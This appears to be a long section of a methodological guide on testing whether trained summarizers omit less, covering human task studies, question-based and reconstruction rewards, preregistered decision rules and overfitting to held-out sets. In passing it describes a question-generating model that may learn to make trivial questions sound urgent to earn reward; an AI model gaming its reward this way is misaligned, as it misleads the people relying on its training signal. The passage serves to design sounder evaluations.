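Training the summarizer barely improved nurses' decisions, but nurses with the old summaries opened the full report nearly twice as often as those with the new ones. This suggests that they were looking up the missing information themselves, which took almost a minute per report. Visits to the full report would also fall if the new summaries only looked more complete, but confident mistakes would then rise. Some sessions should withhold the full report to test how well the summaries work without it.

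Tests like this need many decisions. If forty nurses each read ten reports per version, each version gets 400 decisions. If about 80% are right, the difference between two versions has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\times0.8\times0.2/400}$, or 2.8 points, and clustering by nurse and by report makes it larger. Even without clustering, a test would need about 1,000 decisions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference.

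### Tests with human readers

Researchers ran such tests long before language models could summarize. Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992), in *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance*, compared people who read a document with people who read extracts of it made by a simple program. They found no difference in reading comprehension and concluded that extracts can be as informative as the original. The result supports that conclusion only for the content the test covered. If none of the questions needed the deleted sentences, the scores would have been equal however much the program had removed.

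In *A Proposal for Task-based Evaluation of Text Summarization Systems*, Hand noted that developers were then testing their own systems, and described plans for an evaluation based on users' needs. That evaluation, SUMMAC, took place in 1998. It was the first large-scale evaluation of summarizers to be independent of their developers, according to *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* (2000), an overview from NIST, the US standards institute.

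*The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports the results. Sixteen systems and 51 professional information analysts took part, and each analyst worked for 16 to 20 hours. In one task, an analyst read a topic description and a text, then decided whether the document was relevant to the topic. The text was the full news article, a summary of any length, a summary limited to 10% of the article's length, or the first 10% of the article. Analysts weren't told which. The F-score below combines the share of relevant documents they found with the share of their "relevant" decisions that were correct. The last column is calculated from the pooled counts of decisions.

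| What the analysts read | Seconds per decision | F-score | Relevant documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 59 | 0.67 | 41% |
| Summary of any length | 33 | 0.64 | 44% |
| Summary limited to 10% | 20 | 0.53 | 56% |
| First 10% of the article | 23 | 0.42 | 69% |

The shorter texts made analysts overlook relevant documents but not accept more irrelevant ones. False alarms stayed between 5% and 8% of all decisions. Mani and colleagues conclude that the summaries lacked information about the topic, so the result is good evidence that omissions can change professional decisions.

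SUMMAC's better-known result, in the second row of the table, is that summaries as short as 17% of the article nearly halved decision time with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But a difference in F-score had to exceed 0.10 to count as significant, so the test could easily have missed a real loss of 0.05.

The other task for analysts was to sort documents into five categories or "none of the above". No two of the 14 participating systems differed significantly in accuracy, partly because the task was hard even with the full article, which gave an F-score of only 0.50. Analysts also disagreed a lot. When Mani and colleagues gave full articles to separate groups, all the analysts agreed on only 16.6% of the relevance decisions and 19.5% of the category decisions. If people disagree that often with the full document, a modest improvement in the summary is hard to detect.

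In the category task, a software bug also gave every analyst the same 20 unhelpful "first 10%" texts, and that version scored 0.03. The rotation described above prevents this.

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, tested newer summarizers, including GPT-3, on three tasks. They prepared ten versions of each item: the full text, a human summary and eight automatic ones, all the summaries being of similar length. They rotated the versions among ten graduate students as in the table of groups above. The students answered questions about news articles, chose topic labels for articles, and rated how similar two articles were. Another ten students answered the questions written from the full articles, which are the ones in this table:

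| Task | Full text | Average of the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered exactly right | 51% in 212 seconds | 24% in 88 seconds |
| Accuracy of topic labels | 88% in 73 seconds | 89% in 30 seconds |
| Squared error in similarity ratings | 0.91 in 38 seconds | 1.02 in 22 seconds |

People finished every task faster with summaries than with the full text and labeled topics just as accurately, but they answered only half as many detailed questions correctly. They judged similarity better with human summaries, with an error of 0.77, but slightly worse with the average summary. Pu and colleagues nevertheless write that summaries in general improved similarity judgments.

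The summarizers' ranking also depended on the task. GPT-3's general summaries ranked second for topic labels and second to last for questions. Across systems, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. A summarizer trained to keep details might therefore show a clear gain on one task and none on the other.

When Pu and colleagues wrote questions and answers from the human summaries, students with the human summary got 54% exactly right and students with the full article got only 32%, apparently because the answer key left out some answers that the article supported. On the questions written from the article, the order reversed, and students with the human summary got 27% while those with the article got 51%. A task's right answers must therefore come from the source or from the outcome of the work, not from one of the summaries.

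Replacing the human reader with a model makes such tests cheaper but brings back the problems of automatic readers. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes an OpenAI model trained to summarize a book in sections and then summarize the summaries. OpenAI trained it on people's judgements of the summaries, without using any question score. One test used NarrativeQA, a set of questions about whole books and film scripts, based on their Wikipedia summaries. A separate model answered the questions from the OpenAI model's summaries without seeing the books.

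Answers based on the final short summaries scored 18.5 for word overlap with the right answers, and those based on the longer summaries one level below scored 21.0. The best earlier system, which could search the full text, scored 32.0. The answering model accounts for part of this difference, since smaller versions of it did substantially worse with the summaries. Questions based on Wikipedia summaries are also unlikely to cover a minor detail that matters to one reader.

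### MaxIM's reading and dialogue tests

Jeong and colleagues tested MaxIM, their incremental summarizer, on questions and in use. For training, a model wrote questions about each paper, with instructions that answering each one should require several sections. The training isn't adversarial, because nothing rewarded the model for writing questions that exposed omissions.

The summarizer reads a paper in up to 25 pieces of about 500 tokens, so a fact it drops from its running summary can't return unless a later piece repeats it. The untrained model filled its space early, taking in 49.8% of the claims in the first five pieces but only 15.4% in the last five. The fully trained model took in 50.2% and 26.8%, respectively.

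The question score arrives only after the last piece, so by itself it doesn't tell the summarizer which rewrite lost a needed fact. Jeong and colleagues' critic, $q$, therefore gives a reward after every rewrite, based on how much the summary $z$ raises the probability of the five expected answers $y_1,\dots,y_5$:

$$r=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl[\log q(y_i\mid z)-\log q(y_i\mid \text{no summary})\bigr].$$

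If the summary raises an answer's probability from 0.25 to 0.75, that answer contributes log 0.75 − log 0.25 = log 3, or about 1.1. The subtraction keeps easy questions from making an empty summary look informative. The critic's score correlated with the question score at 0.32 with the subtraction and only 0.05 without it. A second reward compares the probability of each word in the new summary with and without the previous summary and the latest piece. An invented claim is about equally probable either way, so it adds little or nothing to this reward.

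In the dialogue test, the summarizer's notes covered a user's goals, preferences and mood. The assistant saw these notes, the previous exchange and the user's latest message, but nothing earlier. Without notes, it saw only the two latest turns. A trained model played the user, following a hidden description of that user's state. GPT-4.1 rated satisfaction from 1 to 10 after seeing the conversation and the hidden description, but not the notes.

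The table compares the training target, which was the accuracy of the final notes, with two other checks on those notes and with the change in satisfaction relative to no notes:

| How the note-taker was trained | Training target, out of 10 | Supported claims | Contradicted claims | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 8.32 | 18.7 | 11.0% | −0.09 |
| Step-by-step rewards only | 8.33 | 20.5 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
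| Final reward only | 8.79 | 23.1 | 7.0% | −0.30 |
| MemAgent, an earlier method with only a final reward | 8.98 | 21.0 | 9.4% | −0.28 |
| Full method | 9.00 | 40.3 | 4.3% | +0.05 |

Training on the final reward alone improved all three measures of the notes but made the conversations worse. A team that evaluated only the notes would have chosen the trained model over the untrained one.

Jeong and colleagues attribute the harm to errors in the middle of conversations, but they support this with contradiction rates from the final notes, which don't fit the explanation well. The untrained note-taker had the highest contradiction rate in the table, yet it did much less harm than the two methods trained only on a final reward. The explanation may still be right, but testing it would require checking the notes after every turn.

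The full method's benefit over no notes, +0.05 points, is also uncertain. The p-values for the two large losses, 0.008 and 0.021, imply a standard error of about 0.12 points, so the benefit is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that the full method beats the two methods with only a final reward is much stronger, with leads of 0.35 and 0.34 points and p-values below 0.004.

One reason for the small benefit is that the assistant already scored 8.58 without notes, so many conversations hardly needed them. Notes should help more in long conversations. Jeong and colleagues picked out the 158 cases in which the assistant without notes took at least ten turns. In these cases, satisfaction was 8.08 without notes, and the full method raised it by 0.11. The full method also shortened the conversations from 12.6 turns to 10.7, but every other kind of notes shortened them to between 10.8 and 11.1,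 including the kinds that lowered satisfaction. Cases chosen because one run was unusually long will tend to be shorter in any second run. None of these tests involved human participants.

### Training rewards without questions

If question scores are easy to overfit, a team might prefer to train without questions. Two methods from 2026 do this, and both were evaluated with task tests.

*SUMONE* trains its summarizer on the histories of agents that search the web or write software. The procedure cuts each history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them for a frozen model to restore with the summary's help. Another model then judges recall (how much of each block the attempt recovered) and precision (how much of the attempt is correct). The reward is

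$$R=\text{average of (recall + precision)}-0.1\times\frac{\text{summary length}}{\text{maximum length}}.$$

A summary with a recall of 0.6, a precision of 0.8 and half the maximum length gets a reward of 1.4 − 0.05, or 1.35. If the hidden block were the second sentence of the refrigerator notice, a summary would earn credit for including 7 a.m., whether or not anyone needed it.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* uses a reward called Delta-KL, which depends on what a model does next. A frozen solver reasons about a problem for 4,096 tokens, and the procedure samples eight continuations. It then replaces the reasoning with a summary plus the last 128 tokens and measures how much less probable the same continuations become. For token $y_i$ of a continuation,

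$$\Delta_i(s)=\log p(y_i\mid s)-\log p(y_i\mid\text{full reasoning}),$$

where $s$ is the summary with the last 128 tokens. A plain average of these differences would favour copying the end of the reasoning, because recent text predicts most of the next words. The reward therefore gives each token a weight $w_i=\max(0,-\Delta_i(\text{tail}))$, where the tail is a copy of the most recent text that is as long as the summary and the 128 tokens together:

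$$R(s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\min(\Delta_i(s),0)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This is the score for one continuation, and the method averages it over the eight.

Suppose a continuation of the refrigerator case contains the word "measles", and the solver gives it a probability of 0.8 with the full text, 0.1 with the tail alone and 0.4 with a candidate summary. The word's weight is log 8, or 2.08, and the summary's score on it is log 0.5, or −0.69. A word like "the", which has the same probability in all three cases, has a weight of zero. A summary that let the solver predict "measles" as well as the full text did would score zero, the maximum.

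Delta-KL thus rewards information that changes the solver's next steps. A detail such as "7 a.m." gets no reward if the solver wouldn't use it, which is an advantage over reconstruction. But the sampled continuations are at most 1,024 tokens long, so a fact that matters only much later also gets no reward, and neither does a fact that the solver wrongly ignores when it has the full text. A summarizer trained this way for nurses would learn to overlook the same facts as the model used in their place.

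Both methods helped agents finish tasks. *SUMONE* compared its summarizer with others of the same size on DeepSearchQA, a set of web research questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. CoMem is an earlier method that learns from the behaviour of the agent using the summaries. The last column gives the share of questions about long chat histories that were answered correctly.

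| What the agent or reader got | Web research | Software repairs | Questions about chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Untrained summaries | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summaries trained on a judge's rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| CoMem's summaries | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| SUMONE's summaries | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

SUMONE's agents scored within 0.04 of agents given the full history on both tasks, at about a quarter of the cost. On the chat questions, the same summarizer scored 0.30 below the full history. Summaries from CoMem and from training on a judge's rating did better than those from an untrained summarizer on both tasks but worse on the questions. A question test and a task test can therefore rank the same summarizers in opposite orders. However, the training data were research and software histories and the questions were about chats, so unfamiliar material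 could explain much of the difference. Agents can also repeat a search or reopen a file when their summary lacks something, which a reader who answers from the summary alone can't do.

An agent sometimes scores higher with a summary than with the full source. On web research, an agent running GPT-6 Luna scored 0.38 with the full history and 0.46 with SUMONE's summaries. A long history can distract a model, so a summary may help by leaving things out.

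### When the task shows no difference

A simple model explains when omissions affect a task. Suppose that a decision depends on one fact. Let $k$ be the share of summaries that contain it, $a$ the success rate of users whose summary has it, and $b$ the success rate of users whose summary lacks it. The overall success rate is $ka+(1-k)b$, so if training changes only $k$, the gain is

$$(k_{\text{new}}-k_{\text{old}})(a-b).$$

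If training raises $k$ from 50% to 70%, with $a$ at 90% and $b$ at 40%, the success rate rises by ten percentage points. If $b$ is 85% instead, because users usually succeed without the fact, the success rate rises by only one point, which no test of ordinary size would detect. The summarizer omits less in both cases, so a null result is informative only if $a-b$ is large.

General knowledge can make $b$ high. In Jeong and colleagues' reading test, when the reader could abstain and was penalized for wrong guesses, the untrained model's 100-token summaries scored 7.0 and the trained model's 500-token summaries scored 66.4. When the reader had to choose one of the four options, the scores were 88.3% and 92.1%. Once a summary revealed the paper's topic, the reader could usually rule out the wrong options.

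Skilled users can also recover what a summary omits. On mathematics problems with the larger of two solvers, Delta-KL's trained summaries kept more of the earlier results than untrained ones did (27% against 22%) and contained far fewer errors. They raised the solver's accuracy by 1.6 points over untrained summaries when it had a budget of 32,000 tokens, but made no difference when it had 128,000. The paper suggests that the solver used the extra tokens to work out again what the untrained summaries had left out. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the trained summaries were still 9.4 points ahead at 128,000 tokens, so a larger budget doesn't always make up for an omission.

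Similarly, an expert nurse may know that measles vaccine spoils easily and check it without prompting. The test should therefore include less experienced users and realistic time pressure if both will be present when the summaries are used.

### Planting the needed facts

The surest way to make $a-b$ large is to decide in advance which fact a task will need and write it into the document. For example, one version of an incident report could say that staff must discard the measles vaccine but may keep the flu vaccine, and a second version could say the reverse. Both summarizers summarize both versions, and each nurse gets a summary of only one version. Nurses who rely on general knowledge will tend to make the same choice whichever version they get, so across the two versions they will be right about half the time.

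Before testing any summarizer, the evaluator should estimate $a$ and $b$ in a pilot. Someone writes two summaries by hand that differ only in whether they contain the planted fact, and a few users work with each. If the fact makes little difference to their decisions, the task needs changing.

In the main test, a person checks whether each summary states the planted fact correctly, omits it or distorts it, and the evaluator compares the result with the user's decision. If the new summaries contain the fact more often but decisions don't improve, users may be overlooking it in dense text. If decisions improve but the fact appears as often as before, clearer writing may be the cause.

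The Delta-KL paper includes a small example of a task with a known requirement. A solver had to work through 64 multiplication problems in order, while its reasoning was regularly replaced with a short summary. To continue correctly, it needed to know which problems it had finished. Training raised the share of summaries that gave this information from 51.8% to 90.0%, and the share of right answers rose from 72.9% to 82.2%. Summaries written by a fixed rule, which always gave the information, led to 87.5% right answers, which shows how much room for improvement was left.

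Choosing details by their position in a document can serve the same purpose as planting them. Jeong and colleagues built a test from technical details that appeared only in the third to seventh pieces of a paper, so the summarizer had to keep them through 13 to 22 further rewrites. The untrained model scored 17.4, the model trained on the question reward alone scored 32.2, and the full method scored 48.6. But they also trained on papers with questions about those same early pieces, so the scores show that a summarizer can learn to keep early details when trained on questions about them, not that it would keep them without such training.

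For a summarizer trained against a questioner, the planted facts should include facts of the types, and in the passages, that the audit found the questioner neglecting. Whoever writes them shouldn't see the questioner's output. The facts must also match the document's tone, because a summarizer may keep a sentence just because it stands out. Some tasks should still use unaltered documents, because planted facts can show whether the summarizer keeps information that a decision depends on, but not how often ordinary documents contain it.

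## Deciding whether omission fell

The team should write down what will count as success before anyone scores a summary. A finished study contains half a dozen gains of different sizes, and a team that hopes for good news can usually find one to quote.

### A rule fixed in advance

In *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer urge language researchers to file their hypotheses, measures, sample size and analysis on a public site that time-stamps them. They accept later changes to the plan if the final report explains them. The practice is still uncommon in the field, according to *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of software that classifies conflicts between Chinese laws. Its researchers registered a fixed sample size of 18, promised not to extend it, and tied their random seeds to the registered file's digital fingerprint so that they couldn't try many seeds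 and keep the best.

The hardest number to set is the smallest gain on human questions worth having. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest asking how small a result could be and still change practice. For a summarizer, length helps answer this. In the earlier table of controls, the untrained summarizer gained eight points from 50 extra words, so at that rate 20 extra words would add about three. If a clinic would happily accept summaries 20 words longer, a gain of less than three points doesn't justify a training run, because the extra words would achieve as much.

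Requiring a minimum gain above zero also guards against improvements due to chance. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested classifier updates on data held out from the start. Among updates that had raised the validation score by any amount, 12.5% to 25.6% brought no improvement on the held-out data, depending on the collection. The share was 38% to 64% for validation gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points. Sunaryono's own rule accepts an update only if the lower bound on its gain, measured on data that played no part in choosing the update, exceeds a preset minimum. At most 1.7% of the updates it accepted were false improvements.

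Here is an invented study of one summarizer trained against a moving probe. The gains are over the untrained version.

| Questions from | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The training questioner's family | 14 |
| Fresh questioners of the same family | 11 |
| Other model families | 7 |
| People | 5 (95% interval 1.3 to 8.7) |

In the task test, users made the right decision 80% of the time with either version. The team had registered these conditions:

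| Condition | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The interval for the human-question gain lies above zero | 1.3 to 8.7 | met |
| The same interval lies above 3 points | 1.3 to 8.7 | undecided |
| Average length stays within 3 words of the untrained summaries | 101 words against 100 | met |
| The interval for added false claims per summary stays below 0.1 | −0.02 to 0.08 | met |
| The 90% interval for task success excludes a loss of 5 points | −4.6 to 4.6 | met |

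The second verdict is "undecided" because three points lies inside the interval. An interval of 0.2 to 2.6 would have meant a real gain too small to matter. If the true gain is five points, a new study would need about 500 documents for a 50% chance that the whole interval is above three, and about 1,000 for an 80% chance. The team can't keep adding documents to the old study until the interval is above three, because each extra check is another chance for that to happen by luck.

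A claim that task success is unchanged also needs an interval. An observed difference of zero in a small test is compatible with a large loss, so the team has to show that any loss is smaller than some bound. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which uses one test for a difference above an upper bound and another for a difference below a lower bound. If the 90% interval for the difference lies between the two bounds, the team can reject differences beyond either one. Here the team chose a bound of five points because success rates already vary by about that much between the clinic's shifts. With a bound of three points, the same result would have been inconclusive.

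The team has to set the bound before seeing the interval. If it chooses five points afterward, it can say only that the data exclude larger effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes this distinction about its own results, and treats an endpoint as inconclusive when the data exclude only effects too large to be a sensible bound.

A finding of "no loss" in success is enough if the team trained the summarizer to save users from opening the full report and the study also measured a saving of time. If the team wanted fewer wrong decisions, the study failed.

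At most, these numbers show that the trained summarizer's summaries let the reader answer about five more of every hundred human questions than summaries of equal length, for documents and users like these. The true figure could plausibly be between one and nine. This result is about coverage, and a claim about omission needs the earlier breakdown of wrong answers, with its own interval. Crediting the adaptive question generator would also require better results than the fixed-list summarizer's and more than one training run.

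### Using the transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is 5/14, or 0.36, so about a third of the gain on the training family's questions carries over to people's questions. Write $H$ for the human-question gain, $F$ for the own-family gain and $R$ for their ratio. If the errors in the two gains are independent, then

$$\text{SE}(R)\approx\frac{1}{|F|}\sqrt{\text{SE}_H^2+R^2\,\text{SE}_F^2}.$$

With a standard error of 1.87 points for each gain, the ratio's standard error is 0.14 and its interval runs from 0.08 to 0.64. This interval is wide, and it gets much wider when the own-family gain is small. Suppose the true own-family gain is 2 and the true human-question gain is 1, for a ratio of 0.5. Sampling error could easily produce an estimated own-family gain of 0.5 in one study and −0.5 in the next. If the estimated human-question gain stayed at 1, the ratio would be 2 and then −2. The formula also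 becomes unreliable when $F$ is close to zero compared with its standard error.

The decision should rest on the human-question gain rather than the ratio, which only describes how far the training score overstated that gain. A summarizer that gains 2 on both measures has a perfect ratio of 1, but readers would be better off with one that gains 14 on the training score and 5 on human questions.

The drop from 14 to 5 gives a rough idea of what the summarizer learned. Of the nine points lost, three seem to depend on the particular questioner, four on its family, and two on habits that model families share but people don't. Each difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so none of these steps is certain by itself, although the total drop is.

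### When the results conflict

Sometimes questions from every model family show a gain but people's questions show none. The interval for people's questions may be wide, since −2 to 5 is compatible with a gain of four points. If it is narrow, the team can reweight the models' questions so that each type is as common as it is among people's questions. In the earlier example with four question types, this lowers the own-family gain from 13.8 points to 6.6. If reweighting closes the gap, the question mix was the cause. Otherwise, the next possible causes to check are wording and answer keys, so a person should rewrite a hundred of the models' questions in a user's words, check their keys and rescore them.

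When summaries improve on human questions but not in the task, the reason is often that the task didn't depend on the added facts. The score on essential questions is the quickest check, because added supplementary details shouldn't change many decisions. If that score did improve, the pilot with handwritten summaries can show whether the added facts matter to the task. If they do, watching a few people work with the new summaries should show whether people overlook those facts.

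If the gain vanishes at equal length, the summarizer may have learned only how to use its allotted length. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* includes two controls for length that a team can borrow. In one, the researchers prompted the untrained summarizer to write fewer words and raised its length cap, so that it hit the cap about as often as the trained one. In the other, they trained a summarizer for 40 steps on the length penalty alone. If a summarizer trained only on length matched the question-trained one on human questions, the questioner would have contributed nothing, and a better length instruction would take less compute.

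The human-question gain can also come almost entirely from questions that resemble the training ones. To check, the team marks each human question answered by the same fact as one of the questioner's questions about that document. Suppose that 480 of 1,200 questions match and improve by 11 points, while the other 720 improve by one. The overall gain is still five points, but the summarizer has barely improved on facts that the questioner's questions didn't cover. Before accepting that conclusion, the team should check the pasting logs, because questions copied from a chatbot would produce the same pattern. It should then collect more of the unmatched kinds of questions, since an estimate from 720 questions is imprecise.

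The trained summarizer may show an average gain on people's questions but none on those from fresh questioners. In that case, training has probably replaced some omissions with others. Raters who don't know where the questions came from should grade the importance of those that only the trained summarizer fails. If nearly all are trivial, like the question about 7 a.m., the change was an improvement. If many are essential, people's questions didn't cover something readers need, and the summarizer shouldn't pass. If there is no gain on people's questions either, the summarizer has probably learned to include what one questioner asks about and little else.

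### What to change after a failure

If the gain drops sharply outside the training family, the team can train against several families at once, with a different family writing each batch of questions. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Pooling questions from several models removed most of the self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' tests, but Elazar and Goldberg found that five adversaries did only slightly better than one. In SummQ, Wang and colleagues tripled one kind of agent at a time. Using three quiz writers raised ROUGE-1 from 39.30 to 40.40, while using three summary reviewers raised it to 41.20, but all the agents were copies of one model.

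Human-written seed questions are a better remedy when evaluations by models show a gain and evaluations by people don't. The team counts how often people ask each type of question and assigns types to the question generator in the same proportions. Showing the generator the seeds without assigning types may help less, because the model that Sharma and colleagues trained on reviewers' questions copied the tone of those questions but not their depth.

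If the extra content is mostly trivia, the reward should depend on importance. With a weight $u(q)$ for each question, the questioner's objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,u(q)\,v(q,a,x)\,\bigl(1-c(q,a,s)\bigr)\,\right].$$

In the refrigerator example, the 7 a.m. question earned 1 and the measles question 0.5. If essential questions weigh 3 and supplementary ones 1, the measles question earns 1.5 and the 7 a.m. question still earns 1. The summarizer's reward needs the same weights. People can't grade every training question, so a model has to assign most of the weights, and the questioner may learn to make trivia sound urgent ("At what critical time did staff move the stock?"). People should therefore keep grading a sample throughout training.

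Each of these changes requires new held-out questions, which should come from new writers and concern new documents. A team that raises the weight on caveats because the last summarizer did badly on them has designed its training around the old test. If the team takes seeds from the old human set, it is training on test questions. A model family that joins the training can no longer serve as an outside check.

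### How a held-out set wears out

A team that never trains on the held-out questions can still overfit to them by using them to choose a checkpoint. Suppose it scores 20 checkpoints that all have the same true coverage, and the measured difference between any two has a standard error of 1.2 points. Each checkpoint's score then has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.2/√2, or 0.85 points. The highest of 20 normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will overstate that checkpoint's coverage by about 1.6 points. If the team reported a gain of five points, the true gain would be about 3.4.

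*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates this bias as the noise times $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ candidates. For 20 candidates the factor is 2.45, which is an upper bound. Which noise is multiplied by this factor matters more. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) points out that noise shared by all the candidates, such as an unusually hard set of questions, shifts every score equally and so can't favour any of them. The full standard error of a single score includes this shared noise, so using it would exaggerate the bias.

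Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect in 75 training runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test items. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on those items and by 0.05 points on the other half. With small tests, the bias can be larger than most real gains. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), choosing the best of 100 prompts on 100 items overstated accuracy by 8.8 points on one task.

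The damage grows when each result guides the next choice. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the label. The analyst kept 500 attributes whose correlation with the label looked similar in both sets, and built a classifier from them. It scored over 63% on the held-out records, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new records.

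Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. The program compares a result's average on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added. According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a companion paper by the same group, the number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted results it catches grows no faster than the square of that size.

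Thresholdout is not much use for a test with 150 documents. In the simulation, its answers could be off by four points even with 10,000 held-out records, and the gain in the invented study is only five points. But the idea of revealing as little as possible still applies. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, using the same 2,000 test items throughout. Accepting the best-looking change each time led to 75 false improvements over 30 runs, about a fifth of the changes accepted. Their method returned only the decision to accept or reject and required stronger evidence as the rounds went on. It accepted no false improvements, and the final classifiers were practically as good.

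Requiring stronger evidence in later rounds makes small gains harder to detect. By their formula, a test with 1,200 independent questions, a quarter of which change outcome, could reliably detect a gain of about 4.6 points in the first round. By the tenth round, with one candidate tested per round and none yet accepted, the gain would have to be about 6.2 points.

Reusing test data often does less harm in practice than the theory allows. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and deliberately used the test data to choose their settings. For 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the inflation in scores was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and rankings barely changed. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of over a hundred machine-learning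 competitions that found little severe overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings were stable when every model got the same tuning, which is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for a summarizer test. They warn that a model tuned on the test has an advantage over one that wasn't. Comparing the best of 20 trained checkpoints with a single untrained summarizer gives the trained summarizer that advantage.

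A team should therefore have three sets of human questions. It can use the first freely to choose settings and checkpoints. Someone outside the team scores the summarizer on the second, a few times at most, and reports only pass or fail. Nobody opens the third until the summarizer is final, and afterwards it joins the first. *PragReST* (2026) avoids the expense of human questions at this stage by picking its checkpoint with new questions from its own generator. This leaks no information about the test, but for a summarizer it would favour the checkpoint that best suits the generator.

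### What a report should disclose

The report of such a study should include:

- the decision rule, the date of its registration, and every departure from it with the reason
- the number of training runs and checkpoints, and how the team chose the summarizer it tested
- the exact versions of the questioner, reader and judge, and any change of version during the study
- who wrote the human questions, what they had seen, and how many questions the team removed and why
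- the gains on questions from the training family, fresh questioners, other families and people, each with its interval and number of documents
- the scores of the fixed-list summarizer and the controls, especially the closed-book baseline (before Jeong and colleagues rewrote the wrong options in their multiple-choice questions, a reader with no summary got 67.5% right, and afterwards it got 27.6%)
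- the average length and number of false claims for each version's summaries
- the gain on essential questions, and the share of wrong answers due to omission
- the task results with the bounds set in advance, even if nothing changed
- how many times anyone scored a summarizer on the held-out questions, and what the team changed after each result
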